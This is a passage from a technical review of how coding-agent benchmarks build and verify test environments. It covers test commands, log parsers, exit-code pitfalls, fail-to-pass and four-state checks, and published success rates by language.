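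| A start in a subfolder | `pytest` finds no tests, or the wrong ones | `cd server && pytest` |
| A build step | `ctest`, a runner for C++ projects, tests the old program | `cmake --build build && ctest --test-dir build` |

The runner in the first row belongs to Django, a web framework in SWE-bench. SymPy, an algebra library in the same benchmark, has a runner called `bin/test`, but `pytest` can also run its tests. *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write specifications for existing code, switched SymPy to `pytest` and then had to change the result parser too, because `pytest` prints its results in another format.

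*Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) notes that a missing service is easy to overlook because `pytest` can still collect the tests that need it. Starting the server in T works only if the server fits in the same container as the project. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, reports this limitation in its own pipeline, which covers few systems that need several services.

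In these cases a sound environment looks broken, but a broken one can also look sound if the command finds the wrong tests. Suppose a repository holds a large Java program and a small Python script for publishing releases. If you run `pytest` from the top folder, it finds the script's three tests and they pass, even though the environment has no Java compiler.

A missing build step can also hide faults. If T does not recompile a C++ project after the patches are applied, the old program passes its old tests even when the candidate patch doesn't compile. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore have their build agent add a recompilation command, as *RepoLaunch* does.

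A fixed command also affects which projects get into a benchmark. Vergopoulos and colleagues criticise R2E, an earlier benchmark that used a default setup and discarded every project where that setup failed. That left 246 tasks, with a bias against projects that are complicated to install.

### Writing T to match the build script

The alternative is to write T separately for each repository, together with the build script P, as MEnvAgent does. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same. Once another agent has finished the Dockerfile, a "test manager" agent writes a shell script for that container. A "test analyst" agent then builds the image, applies the reference patch and runs the script. If only the script is at fault, the test manager is the only agent that has to revise its work.

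The order matters because T relies on choices that P makes. Suppose that P installs the packages for `tidebook` in a separate Python environment:

```bash
# in the build script P
python3.10 -m venv /opt/tide
/opt/tide/bin/pip install -r /tidebook/requirements.txt

# in the test configuration T
cd /tidebook
source /opt/tide/bin/activate
service postgresql start
pytest tests/test_tidebook.py
```

If T omits the `source` line, the shell looks for `pytest` outside `/opt/tide` and doesn't find it. The same happens if T activates `/opt/venv`, a common name for a virtual environment folder. If P never installed PostgreSQL, the `service` line fails. T and P are each reasonable alone, and either could have caused the failure in the log.

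Some mismatches produce no error. If P installs the project with `pip install .`, pip copies the code to another folder. The tests may then import this copy, so they give the same results before and after a coding agent edits the repository. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instruct the build agent for *RepoClean*, a benchmark on removing obsolete code, to test the live repository rather than a packaged copy. The command `pip install -e .` allows this by linking to the repository instead of copying it.

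*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 11,133 tasks in 11 languages, describes a case where only the test command was wrong. A language model wrote a test command for a Java project that named a module called `project-aggregator`. Maven, the Java build tool, reported that the module didn't exist and listed the three that did. The model replaced the wrong name with two of the listed ones and left the installation commands unchanged. A system that attributed every failure to the environment might have rebuilt a container that already worked.

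*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) describes a compromise between a fixed T and a written T. The build agent records the test command it used, but nobody runs that command later. Instead, the grader detects the test framework at the commit being tested and uses one standard command for that framework. The build agent has to make the standard command work. This keeps an agent's mistakes out of the grading command and lets a single parser handle every repository, but it probably makes projects with unusual test runners harder to include.

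### Two readings of one log

A grading run for `tidebook` applies the test patch and the candidate patch, starts the database server and calls `pytest`. Take the careless patch from earlier, which deletes the letter "m" and crashes on feet. Suppose also that the maintainer has marked `test_save` to be skipped when no server answers, and that the server failed to start. The log could then look like this:

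```text
collected 4 items
tests/test_tidebook.py .Fs.

PASSED tests/test_tidebook.py::test_metres
PASSED tests/test_tidebook.py::test_below_datum
SKIPPED [1] tests/test_tidebook.py:19: no database server
FAILED tests/test_tidebook.py::test_feet - ValueError: could not...
1 failed, 2 passed, 1 skipped in 0.21s
EXIT_CODE=1
```

SetUpAgent adds the option `-rA` to `pytest` commands to print the lines with test names. The last line comes from the method in *SWE-Factory*. Directly after the test command, the script stores the exit code with `rc=$?` and prints it after a fixed marker. The grader reads only this marked exit code and counts zero as a pass and any other number as a fail.

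A parser instead reads the lines with names and looks up each required test. For this patch, both methods reach the same verdict. They differ once the maintainer's own patch replaces the careless one:

| Candidate patch | Summary line | Exit code | Verdict from exit code | Verdict from parsed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the letter "m" | 1 failed, 2 passed, 1 skipped | 1 | Fail | Fail, because of `test_feet` and `test_save` |
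| The maintainer's | 3 passed, 1 skipped | 0 | Pass | Fail, because of `test_save` |

`pytest` returns zero because no test failed. The parser finds no result for `test_save`, since the line about the skipped test gives a line number instead of a name, and SWE-bench counts a missing result as a failure. Judged by the exit code, the maintainer's patch passes, which happens to be correct, but a patch that stopped the program from saving anything would pass too. Using the parsed log wrongly marks the maintainer's patch as failing, but anyone who investigates the failure is led to the missing server.

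Exit codes also give little information about why a run failed. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, 1 means some tests failed, 3 means an internal error, 4 means a usage error, and 5 means the runner collected no tests. *SWE-Factory* treats all four as failures. In the Home Assistant case, where the module `pyrainbird` was missing, the exit code was 4 and no tests had run.

Guo, Wang and colleagues checked their method by hand on 2,085 test logs and found that the exit code was right every time. This is good evidence that common test runners return the right codes. But the researchers only labelled each whole run as a pass or fail, which is all an exit code can indicate. They had also excluded nine runs without a valid exit code, typically because the script had stopped unexpectedly or had no explicit exit statement.

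The method did less well at finding tasks that go from fail to pass. Of the 778 tasks it accepted, 60 were wrong, all because the tests couldn't start on the old code. Usually they imported something that only the reference patch adds, such as the function `to_bool` in a task from attrs, a Python library. A crash on import and a failed comparison both give a nonzero code, so they can't be distinguished by exit code.

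Guo, Wang and colleagues recommend following SWE-bench in removing tasks that require names a solver can't guess from the task description. Wang, Ramalho and colleagues keep many of these tasks as feature requests and add the missing names to the descriptions as hints.

### Writing and testing the parser

Exit codes are appealing because they need no parser. Each test runner has its own output format, and projects change it further with options and plug-ins. SetUpAgent chooses from a fixed set of parsers. *SWE-Bench++* tries fixed parsers first and, if they fail, asks a language model to write a new one. When this second step was turned off, *SWE-Bench++* lost about 16% of its tasks, mostly from repositories with unusual or noisy output.

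A generated parser also needs testing, because one that reported "passed" for every test would look correct whenever all the tests passed. Wang, Ramalho and colleagues have a model change test assertions so that the tests must fail. They accept the parser only if it reports these failures.

Badertdinov and colleagues generate a parser for each repository from the logs of successful runs and try again up to five times if it cannot read other logs. Their example for Elixir, a programming language, shows a typical trap. Elixir's test runner prints a line for every test it has run and lists the failures separately:

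```text
* test saves a reading (12.3ms) [L#42]
1) test saves a reading (StoreTest)
```

The first line looks like a pass, so the parser provisionally records the test as passed. The second line means the same test failed, so the parser has to change the result to a failure. A parser that matched only lines of the first kind would report every failed test as passed.

For some languages, even a careful parser of the printed output is not enough. In Scala projects, the order and names of the tests in that output can vary between runs. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore prefer an XML report, a structured file that many test runners can write, and have T print it into the log.

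Handwritten parsers can be wrong too. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the original SWE-bench parser had missed 55 pass-to-pass tests in a single Django task. A corrected parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the benchmark. It also revealed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite that had counted as solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the two selections overlap, so their numbers should not be added together.

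A parser that misses a test can make grading too strict or too lenient, depending on when it misses the test. If it misses `test_save` only during grading, a good patch fails. If it already misses `test_save` when the builders list the required tests, the test is left off, and a patch can break it without penalty.

### Checking that the run was complete

A parser can only read what the run has printed. *SWE-Bench++* therefore has a language model inspect the log of each new environment before any parsing. The model checks three things:

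- The test runner started and finished without crashing.
- The log contains the names of individual tests.
- The run covered all the intended tests, rather than ending quietly after an error in one part of the project.

The model must also decide which test failures are acceptable. It may accept failures caused by a bug in the project, missing login details or the lack of a graphics processor. It must reject the environment if a test fails because of a missing library, a crashed compiler or a syntax error in the test code. *EnvPilot* (2026) applies similar rules and also rejects a run that found no tests, since all its repositories have tests.

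The coverage check is the hardest to apply from a log alone. A log that ends with "3 passed" looks complete to a reader who does not know that the project has 400 tests. The published example from *SWE-Bench++* is also slightly inconsistent about coverage, since the instructions request a field called `allTestsRan` but the sample answer contains `mostTestsRan`.

Builders also disagree about which tests to run. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the test patch changes, which saves time. Badertdinov and colleagues always run the project's full suite, partly to catch side effects. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that running only the changed test files noticeably inflates scores. Running all available developer tests showed that 68 of the 877 patches that had counted as solutions were wrong.

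### A common script for every repository

*RepoClean* moves the differences between projects into a script with a standard interface. For each of its repositories, a build agent writes a Dockerfile and a file called `run_script.sh`, which must support two actions:

```bash
./run_script.sh --action collect --out files.json
./run_script.sh --action run --target-selector tests/test_tidebook.py --out result.json
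```

The first action lists all the test files. The second runs one of them and writes a short report. For the log above, the main part of the report would be:

```json
{
  "action": "run",
  "status": "failed",
  "summary": {"collected": 4, "passed": 2, "failed": 1, "errors": 0, "skipped": 1}
}
```

The script has to write a valid report even when tests fail, so the evaluator can treat a missing or invalid report as a broken script and a nonzero failure count as failed tests. The evaluator can also compare a run with the list from `collect`. No other part of the evaluator depends on which test runner a project uses.

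Yuan and colleagues validate the Dockerfile and the script in two stages. In the first, a tool checks the files' format, builds the image, collects the test files and runs a random sample of up to ten. The environment passes this stage if at least half of the sampled files pass. Otherwise the agent gets the error messages and can usually revise its work, for up to ten attempts in total. The sample stays the same between attempts unless the list of test files changes, so the agent can't pass simply by drawing an easier sample.

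In the second stage, the system runs every test file in a new container. A file passes only if at least one of its tests passes and none fails or stops with an error. This rule excludes files whose tests are all skipped, which exit codes alone can miss. The files that pass become the benchmark's fixed test set.

This procedure can accept a partly broken environment, but it drops any test file that contains a failing test, even if the other forty-nine tests in the file pass. If a missing library breaks a quarter of the test files, the sample will probably still pass, and the second stage will drop the broken files. The benchmark then has fewer tests for that repository, and no error message points to the library.

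### How a script produces a false pass

A shell script normally continues after a failed command, and `$?` holds only the exit code of the most recent one. This makes it easy to lose an error:

```bash
pytest tests/ | tee results.txt
rc=$?
```

The program `tee` saves the output to a file and shows it on the screen. It succeeds even when the tests fail, so `rc` is zero. `set -o pipefail` prevents this by making the whole pipeline fail if any command in it does.

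Badertdinov and colleagues' instructions to their build agent carry the same risk. They recommend shortening the output of noisy commands, especially builds, with `| tail -n 30` "while preserving the exit code". Without `pipefail`, the shell returns the exit code of `tail`, so a failed compilation looks like a success.

The fail-to-pass check catches the mistake with `tee`, because the script returns zero on the old code too. It does not catch an error that affects only some of the tests. Suppose `tidebook` now keeps its tests in two files:

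```bash
pytest tests/test_storage.py
pytest tests/test_parsing.py
rc=$?
```

The exit code of the first command is lost, so a candidate patch that breaks `test_save` still passes. The task looks valid anyway because the new test for negative heights is in the second file, so `rc` is 1 on the old code and 0 with the reference patch.

A script that stops early can be worse. Many projects have their own test script, and one for `tidebook` might begin by checking for the database:

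```bash
pg_isready -q || exit 0
pytest tests/
```

If no server responds, the script ends with exit code 0 before running any tests. This may suit a developer whose laptop has no database. If the server is running when the builders check the task, the exit codes are again 1 and 0, and the task enters the benchmark. If the server later fails to start during grading, every candidate patch passes, including an empty one.

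A grader that looks for each required test by name would reject the patches in both examples, because the log lists `test_save` as failed in the two-file case and contains no test results in the other.

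## What counts as verified

When a build agent reports success, it may have run the project's tests with and without the reference patch, or it may only have confirmed that an installation command finished. Published success rates also depend on the check used, so two rates are comparable only if both rely on the same one. The table lists the common checks roughly from weakest to strongest and, for each one, gives a faulty `tidebook` environment that passes it but fails the next.

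| Criterion | What it establishes | Environment that passes it but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Build commands finish | No command reported an error | The script installs `pytest` but forgets `psycopg2` |
| Static check finds no missing imports | Every import statement matches a package on disk | `psycopg2` is there, but PostgreSQL's client library is not |
| Imports work in the container | The packages load | `psycopg2` loads, but `pytest` is missing |
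| Tests can be collected | The test files load too | A preparation step before every test needs the database, and no server is running |
| Tests run | Each test gives a result | No server is running, but only `test_save` needs it |
| Tests pass with the reference patch | The environment is good enough for these tests | T omits the test patch |
| Fail-to-pass condition holds | The tests also detect the unfixed bug | (last criterion) |

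The missing server appears in two rows because its effect depends on when the tests first connect to the database.

### Commands, files and imports

The easiest check is whether the build script exits with code zero, but *ENVBENCH* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantees little. The benchmark covers 329 Python repositories and 665 Java and Kotlin repositories. A setup method receives a repository and returns a shell script, which the benchmark runs in a fresh container. For Python, the benchmark then runs pyright, a program that analyses code without executing it, and counts the import statements that pyright cannot match to an installed package. A repository counts as a success if the script exits with zero and no imports are missing.

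The best method was a GPT-4o agent with a shell. Its scripts exited with code zero for 310 of the 329 Python repositories (94%), but only 22 (6.69%) met the full criterion. The high rate of zero exits is not surprising, since the final script contained only commands that had already succeeded once in the agent's session and left out any necessary commands the agent hadn't thought of.

One of the repositories is tablib, a library for tables of data. Its configuration file puts the packages for various file formats into optional groups. GPT-4o-mini, asked for a script in a single request, wrote one that finished without an error but did not install these packages. The shell agent, using the same model, installed all the groups with `.[all]`, and its script passed.

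The 6.69% is partly due to the benchmark's design. Eliseeva and colleagues had removed 62 Python repositories that a simple fixed script could configure, which left the harder ones. A repository also fails if a single import is missing anywhere in its code.

That rule rejects some sound environments. Two of the researchers, both experienced Python developers, wrote setup scripts by hand for 30 of the repositories. All 30 scripts finished without an error, but only 20 passed the static check. Some projects still contained imports of Python 2 modules that no longer exist. Others select modules to import at run time, which pyright cannot follow. An environment can fail the static check and still pass every test, so the order in the table is only approximate.

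The static check can also pass environments that don't work, because it looks for a package without loading it. Suppose that the build script for `tidebook` compiles `psycopg2` and then deletes PostgreSQL's client library, `libpq.so.5`, to make the image smaller. Pyright finds the `psycopg2` folder and reports no error, but Python can't import the package because its compiled part needs the deleted library. Eliseeva and colleagues acknowledge that their check misses problems that appear only when code runs. They chose it because it takes little enough compute to use on hundreds of repositories.

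For Java and Kotlin, the benchmark compiles the project instead. This is a much stricter check than looking for package names, because a compiler has to resolve every class and method that the code uses. But `mvn compile`, the command used for Maven projects, does not compile the test code, so the check does not detect a missing test library.

Running `python -c "import psycopg2"` in the finished container would reveal that the client library is missing, provided the command uses the same Python as the tests. But a project's main packages can load even when its test files do not. Zhou and colleagues describe this happening with ERPNext, business software built on the Frappe framework. SetupX produced a container in which `import frappe` and `import erpnext` both worked, but `pytest` listed 260 tests and reported 171 errors during collection because the test files expected a configured Frappe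 site.

### Collecting tests and running them

*Repo2Run* uses the next level and counts an environment as a success if `pytest` can collect the tests. Collection is quick, and a project bug that makes a test fail does not count against the environment. But the test functions never run, so a missing data file, an unset environment variable or a stopped server usually goes undetected.

Zhou and colleagues compare two containers for the Python client of TerminusDB, a database. The client's integration tests send requests to a running TerminusDB server. Qwen Code, a command-line coding agent, started the server, installed the client, collected 1,499 tests and stopped. SetupX also started the server, but then ran a file of integration tests, in which 122 tests passed and 5 were skipped.

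The container from Qwen Code might have passed the same tests, but the agent never ran them. Test collection also did not reveal that the plain command `pytest` did not work in the container. The agent had installed `pytest` in a virtual environment and called it by its full path. A grader that used the plain command would have failed every patch.

One comparison of SetupX and Qwen Code used 22 setups in which several repositories have to work together. Three people graded each result as "Full", "Mostly", "Partial" or "Shallow". "Full" requires a complete installation and a working connection between the repositories, while "Mostly" allows one or two small gaps. The two systems tied at 17 setups if "Mostly" or better counts as success, but if only "Full" counts, SetupX had six and Qwen Code had one.

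"The tests run" is also a vague criterion, because it can be met even when every test fails. Some researchers require at least one test to pass. Eliseeva and colleagues report that the benchmark for Installamatic, an earlier build agent, used this rule. `tidebook` would meet the rule without a database, since `test_metres` needs only Python and the project's code.

### How much the criterion changes the result

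Zhou and colleagues compared the signals that setup tools rely on with an independent verdict. They drew 100 repositories with tests from EnvBench's Python collection, of which 44 were easy, 37 medium and 19 hard. Each tool used the language model qwen3.5-plus, started from the same plain Ubuntu container and had an hour per repository.

The comparison covers three specialised tools: ExecutionAgent, Repo2Run and EnvBench's own setup agent. Their success signals were a Dockerfile that built, an installation command that returned zero, and the status code of the program that ran the setup. Two other agents independently checked each finished container by inspecting it, trying imports and commands from the README, and running the tests. Success rates based on the tools' own signals were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than those based on the independent checks.

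The gap is largest for EnvBench. Zhou and colleagues report that 90% of the repositories passed pyright's static analysis, but only 38% passed when the inspecting agent checked in the container whether the dependencies could be imported.

The gap between 90% and 38% probably does not isolate the difference between static checks and real imports. The 52-point gap equals the top of the range for full verdicts, so 38% looks like the share that passed the whole inspection, including the README commands and the tests. The 90% is also hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Pyright is not among the three signals listed for the comparison, and the hand-written scripts passed pyright on only 20 of 30 repositories from the same collection. The 90% is closer to the rate Eliseeva and colleagues found for scripts that merely exit with code zero.

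The verdict also comes from a language model, which can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a project. And it covers more than a benchmark needs, since a project whose command-line program does not start could still have a good test environment. Even so, the gap is at least 23 points for every tool, which is large enough to make a finished build poor evidence that an environment works.

The success rates reported for *Repo2Run* differ widely between two studies. Hu and colleagues reported 86.0% on 420 Python repositories, counting a repository as a success if its tests could be loaded. Guo and colleagues later ran the same tool on 100 Python tasks from their own benchmark, MEnvBench, and required the tests to pass with the reference patch. *Repo2Run* succeeded on 26% of these tasks with the model Kimi-K2 and 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. When the tests also had to fail without the patch (fail-to-pass),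 the rates were 24% and 27%.

The drop from 86% does not measure the effect of the criterion alone. Hu and colleagues used one state of each repository, whereas the 100 tasks come from five historical versions of each of 20 repositories, and old versions are often harder to install. *Repo2Run* also relies on fixed test commands, so on some tasks it may have been judged on a choice that it does not make. Weaker models are unlikely to explain the drop, since both models in the later study are newer than the 2024 version of GPT-4o that Hu and colleagues used. To estimate the criterion's effect fairly, a study would need to run both checks on the same containers.

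### What the fail-to-pass condition rules out

Passing tests are good evidence only if the test script can report a failure. Consider this test configuration for `tidebook`:

```bash
pytest tests/test_tidebook.py || true
```

The shell runs `true` whenever `pytest` fails, and `true` always returns zero, so the environment would count as executable even if the container had no `pytest`, no `psycopg2` and no database. A script can therefore meet the sixth criterion in the table while the environment fails several of the weaker ones.

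As with the `tee` script, the run on the unfixed code exposes the problem, because that run returns zero too.

Results from *SWE-Factory* suggest that this second run removes many tasks. Guo, Wang and colleagues reran the tests before and after the reference patch in 1,030 environments that their agents had accepted because the tests passed with the patch. In 252 of them, about a quarter, the exit code did not change from nonzero to zero. The script was not necessarily faulty in all of these, because some test patches only add tests for behaviour that already worked, and such tests pass on the old code in any environment.

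### Failing for the wrong reason

The fail-to-pass condition shows that the test result changed, but not why the first run failed. Guo, Wang and colleagues use the term error-to-pass for the 60 tasks that *SWE-Factory* wrongly accepted because the tests could not start on the old code.

The main example is pull request 830 of attrs, which adds the function `to_bool` to convert values to true or false. On the old code, the updated test file cannot import `to_bool`, so no tests run. With the reference patch, `pytest` collects 21 tests and all pass. A coding agent that wrote a correct function but called it `to_boolean` would fail all 21.

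A test file usually covers older functions as well as the new one, and the crash prevented those tests from running on the old code too. A builder who treats a missing result as a failure would list all 21 tests as fail-to-pass, although some might have passed if Python could have loaded the file.

Guo, Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should exclude such tasks because they make models look worse than they are. Their argument is persuasive for a task like attrs 830 if the issue does not mention the name. But they support it with that worked example, not with a count of correct patches that failed only because of a name. If the issue asks for a function called `to_bool`, the task is fair, and a rule that removes every error-to-pass case would still exclude it.

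*SWE-Bench++* argues for keeping many tasks whose tests initially fail because they use names that don't exist yet. New features nearly always introduce new names, so filtering out these tasks also filters out feature requests. The paper puts the share of feature requests in SWE-bench at 9%. The loss is probably greater in compiled languages. In Java or Go, one call to a missing method can stop a whole group of tests from compiling, including tests unrelated to the feature.

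*SWE-Bench++* runs each project in three states instead of two:

| State | Contents | Typical result for a new feature |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Old code, old tests | Builds and runs |
| Before | Old code, new tests | Does not build, because a name is missing |
| After | New code, new tests | Builds, and the new tests pass |

If the project does not build in the second state because of names the pull request introduces, *SWE-Bench++* classifies the task as a feature request. It then counts only newly added tests that pass in the final state as fail-to-pass tests, which excludes older tests in the same file.

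The hints address the remaining fairness problem. A language model compares the description with the tests and rejects tasks that are too ambiguous. If the only problem is that the tests rely on details the issue leaves out, the pipeline copies the signatures (names and inputs) of the missing functions from the reference patch into the description. For attrs 830, the agent would learn that the tests use the name `to_bool`, so it could no longer fail by choosing a different one.

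Giving the agent the new function's signature changes the task, because the agent no longer has to decide how other code will call the function. Leaving the task out is cleaner if the benchmark aims to reproduce the original issue, but adding the signature seems better if it aims to cover feature work. Keeping the task without the signature is hard to defend in either case.

A faulty environment can produce the same pattern. Suppose the `tidebook` environment has Python 3.12, which no longer includes `imp`, and the maintainer's pull request fixed the minus sign and also replaced `imp` with a newer module. `pytest` stops at `import imp` on the old code, and all four tests pass with the reference patch, so the condition holds. But a coding agent that fixes only the minus sign fails, because its version still imports `imp`.

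SWE-bench would discard this task when it searched for import errors, while a check based only on exit codes would accept it. Running the old tests on the old code would reveal the fault. Those tests passed on the maintainer's laptop in 2022, so a crash when they are rerun on the same code suggests a problem with the environment.

### Four states for a dependency upgrade

Two runs are even less informative when the task is to upgrade a dependency, because the pull request then changes the environment as well as the code. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) presents DepBench, a benchmark of 203 such tasks. A coding agent has to install a new version of a package and repair any code that the new version breaks.

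The motivation came partly from an audit of upgrade tasks in *BeyondSWE*. One task was labelled a dependency migration, but its pull request, from the openbench project, reorganised the evaluation of multiple-choice questions and corrected how the program scored answers. If a pull request changes a version number and also fixes an unrelated bug, the tests fail before it and pass after it whether or not the new version broke anything.

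Luo and colleagues therefore split each pull request into three patches. The manifest patch m changes the declared versions of the dependencies, the repair patch c changes the project's code, and the test patch t changes the tests. The letter b stands for the repository before any of this. A function Ω (omega) installs the dependencies, builds the project, runs the tests and returns pass or fail. A task is valid only if all four of these results hold in the same round of checking:

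Ω(b) = pass

Ω(b + m + t) = fail

Ω(b + m + c + t) = pass

Ω(b + c + t) = fail

Unlike SWE-bench's fail-to-pass check, which keeps the environment fixed, Ω's check reinstalls the dependencies for each state, so two runs use the old package version and two use the new one. A compilation error, a crash or a failed test counts as a fail, but a breakdown of the benchmark's own infrastructure does not.

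For example, an update bot for js-wacz, a project that packages web archives, raised the version of the file-finding library glob from 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. Programs can call the library's synchronous search function as `glob.sync` in version 8, but must import it as `globSync` in version 10. A developer then changed the project's code and tests to match.

| State | Version of glob | Project's code calls | Result | Reason |
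|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 8 | `glob.sync` | Pass | The project worked before the upgrade |
| b + m + t | 10 | `glob.sync` | Fail | The old import does not work with version 10 |
| b + m + c + t | 10 | `globSync` | Pass | The code matches the new version |
| b + c + t | 8 | `globSync` | Fail | Version 8 does not export that name |

The last row distinguishes tasks that require the upgrade from ordinary repairs. If a pull request fixes an unrelated scoring error, its code and tests should also work with the old package version, so Ω(b + c + t) would be a pass and the task would be excluded. The first row excludes environments that were broken from the start, such as the `tidebook` container with Python 3.12.

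The check's four conditions can all hold even when an upgrade broke nothing. For example, a project might upgrade its plotting library and add a type of chart that only the new version supports. The old project passes its tests. The new tests fail with the new library and the old code, because the chart function does not exist. They pass with the new library and the new code, and fail with the old library and the new code. A fifth run, with the new library, the old code and the old tests, would show whether the existing project still worked, at least in the behavior the old tests cover.

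DepBench's selection makes such cases less likely. Every pull request began as an automatic version change that needed a person to add code before the project accepted it. Luo and colleagues also considered whether the tests exercise the upgraded package. Of 4,660 candidates, 203 (4.4%) became tasks. Not all of the others failed the four-state check; some dropped out because the pipeline could not separate their patches or build a working environment for them.

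### Must every test pass?

Real projects often have tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the environment. Guo and colleagues still set ε to 0 only if all the tests in T pass. Applying this rule requires no judgement about why a test failed, and anyone with the image can repeat the check. A build agent also cannot pass by attributing its own mistake to the project.

The strict rule applies only to the tests in T, and in MEnvAgent an agent writes T. The agent can leave out a test that needs a closed website, but it could also leave out `test_save` to avoid setting up a database. T could still meet the fail-to-pass condition without `test_save`, because that condition only requires at least one test that detects the bug. If T runs the whole suite instead, a single test that cannot pass excludes the project, which favours projects with well-maintained test suites.

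Zhou and colleagues define a valid environment as one in which none of the project's tests or documented commands fail because of the setup. They sort setup-caused failures into four groups: incompatible dependencies, missing tools such as compilers, incomplete package installation, and a checking method that does not suit the project. Failures caused by a bug in the project's code, a flawed test or an unsupported feature do not count against the environment. Wang, Ramalho and colleagues similarly reject an environment only if tests fail because of its configuration.

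Judging an environment by the cause of its failures comes closer to what a builder wants to know, but the cause is not always clear from the log. A refused connection can mean that the agent forgot to start a server or that an outside service no longer exists. If a language model picks the wrong explanation, a broken environment passes or a good one fails.

SWE-bench avoids the question, since it ignores any test that fails both before and after the reference patch. To see how the rules differ, suppose that `tidebook` has an additional test, `test_download`, which needs a closed website, and that the database server is not running:

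| Rule | `test_download` fails | `test_save` fails | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test in T must pass | Counts | Counts | Rejected, even after someone starts the server, unless T omits `test_download` |
| No setup-caused failures | Does not count | Counts, if the checker finds the cause | Rejected until the server runs |
| Compare each test before and after | Ignored | Ignored | Accepted, with no test of saving |

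In the last row, the task looks valid and the missing server leaves no trace in the verdict.

Records of how the tests ran for the project's own developers can help with this. According to Eliseeva and colleagues, ExecutionAgent's benchmark of 50 repositories includes only projects with logs from continuous integration, and it compares the numbers of passing, failing and skipped tests in the new environment with those in the logs. For `tidebook`, a log from March 2022 would show that `test_save` used to pass, which strongly suggests that something is missing. It would also show `test_download` passing, because the website still existed then. A person or a model would therefore still have to work out which of the two failures a better environment could fix.

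## How often automatic construction succeeds and where it fails

The best build agents in published comparisons succeed on about 40% to 60% of tasks when the tests have to fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. They do much better on Go and Python projects than on C++. Installation problems are the most common cause of failure, but in many other cases the project runs and the test script is faulty.

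### Passing tests in ten languages

Guo and colleagues compared MEnvAgent with earlier systems on their benchmark, MEnvBench. The full benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 200 popular repositories, with 20 repositories in each of ten languages and five historical versions of each repository. The repositories range in size from under 10 megabytes to over 500. Every system had three hours per task and ran with two language models from late 2025, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

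Averaged over the two models, MEnvAgent got the tests to pass with the reference patch on 49.0% of tasks and met the full fail-to-pass condition on 38.4%. SWE-Factory, the strongest earlier system, reached 38.0% and 29.8%. MEnvAgent also took less time, about 60 minutes per task compared with 104 for SWE-Factory. Part of its lead comes from adapting environments it had already built for other versions of the same repository.

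The results behind the averages differ widely by language. The table gives MEnvAgent's results with Gemini 3 Flash, the better of the two models. Each language has 100 tasks, so each percentage is also the number of tasks.

| Language | Tests pass with the reference patch | Tests also fail without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| Go | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| Ruby | 63 | 59 | 4 |
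| JavaScript | 63 | 48 | 15 |
| Rust | 57 | 43 | 14 |
| PHP | 47 | 40 | 7 |
| Java | 43 | 37 | 6 |
| TypeScript | 43 | 35 | 8 |
| C | 46 | 20 | 26 |
| C++ | 26 | 7 | 19 |

In C, the tests passed in 46 environments, but in 26 of those they also passed on the unfixed code. In C++, this happened in 19 of the 26 environments where the tests passed. Counting only passing tests would rank C above Java and TypeScript, although far fewer of C's environments can be used to grade a patch.

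The gap appears in two systems running different models. MEnvAgent with Kimi-K2 lost 26 of 39 passing environments in C and 16 of 23 in C++. SWE-Factory with Gemini 3 Flash lost 19 of 37 in C and 18 of 24 in C++.

One possible cause is a missing build step in T. If T applies the test patch without recompiling the project, both runs use the old test program, and both pass.

MEnvAgent often fails on C++ before any test runs. Guo and colleagues sorted these compilation and execution failures by cause:

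| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler ran out of memory | 22% | Godot, a game engine |
| The project uses an unusual build system | 20% | Drake, a robotics toolkit |
| Very large dependencies failed to install | 18% | MoveIt 2, which plans robot movements |
| System libraries were missing | 8% | Projects that need Qt6Keychain, a password-storage library |
| A download timed out | 5% | Large third-party programs |

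The remaining 27% have no named category. Running out of memory is partly a limit of the test machine, since the same build script might work in a larger container, but an agent can also reduce memory use by compiling fewer files at once. Each unusual build system needs its own setup steps, which the agent has to work out within a limited number of attempts.

Guo and colleagues found that the fail-to-pass rate falls in every language as repositories get larger, which they attribute to more complicated dependencies and longer builds.

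### What happens to each attempt

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark, shows at which step the attempts fail. It contains 334 issues from 40 repositories in nine languages. The projects are moderately popular and at most 100 megabytes, and the pull requests were created after July 2025. The build agent receives the repository, the issue and the project's own fix. It must return a Docker environment and a test script that together meet the fail-to-pass condition. The evaluator runs the tests three times to catch flaky results.

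Fu and colleagues tested ten models with SWE-Builder, the part of SWE-Factory that builds environments. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest fail-to-pass rate, at 37.7%, followed by Kimi-K2 at 37.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 35.5%, GPT-5 mini 34.1%, and the weakest model, GPT-OSS-20B, 17.2%.

They also ran the models with RepoLaunch and recorded how often each system submitted an environment as finished. The averages across models are:

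| System | Submitted as finished | Met the fail-to-pass condition | Working share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Builder | 45.9% | 30.6% | 67% |
| RepoLaunch | 22.4% | 8.9% | 40% |

About two in three of SWE-Builder's submissions therefore worked, compared with two in five of RepoLaunch's. The comparison is slightly unfair to RepoLaunch, because its designers had originally done two of the steps by hand, including the check with the reference patch, and Fu and colleagues had to automate both for the experiment.

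For SWE-Builder, they also broke down the unsuccessful attempts. Together with the successes, the shares account for all the runs:

| Outcome | Share of runs | Did the agent submit? |
|---|---|---|
| The Docker image does not build | 36.1% | No |
| The test script is missing or unusable | 18.1% | No |
| The script passes on the unfixed code | 12.7% | Yes |
| The image builds, but the tests lack a dependency | 2.6% | Yes |
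| The environment works | 30.6% | Yes |

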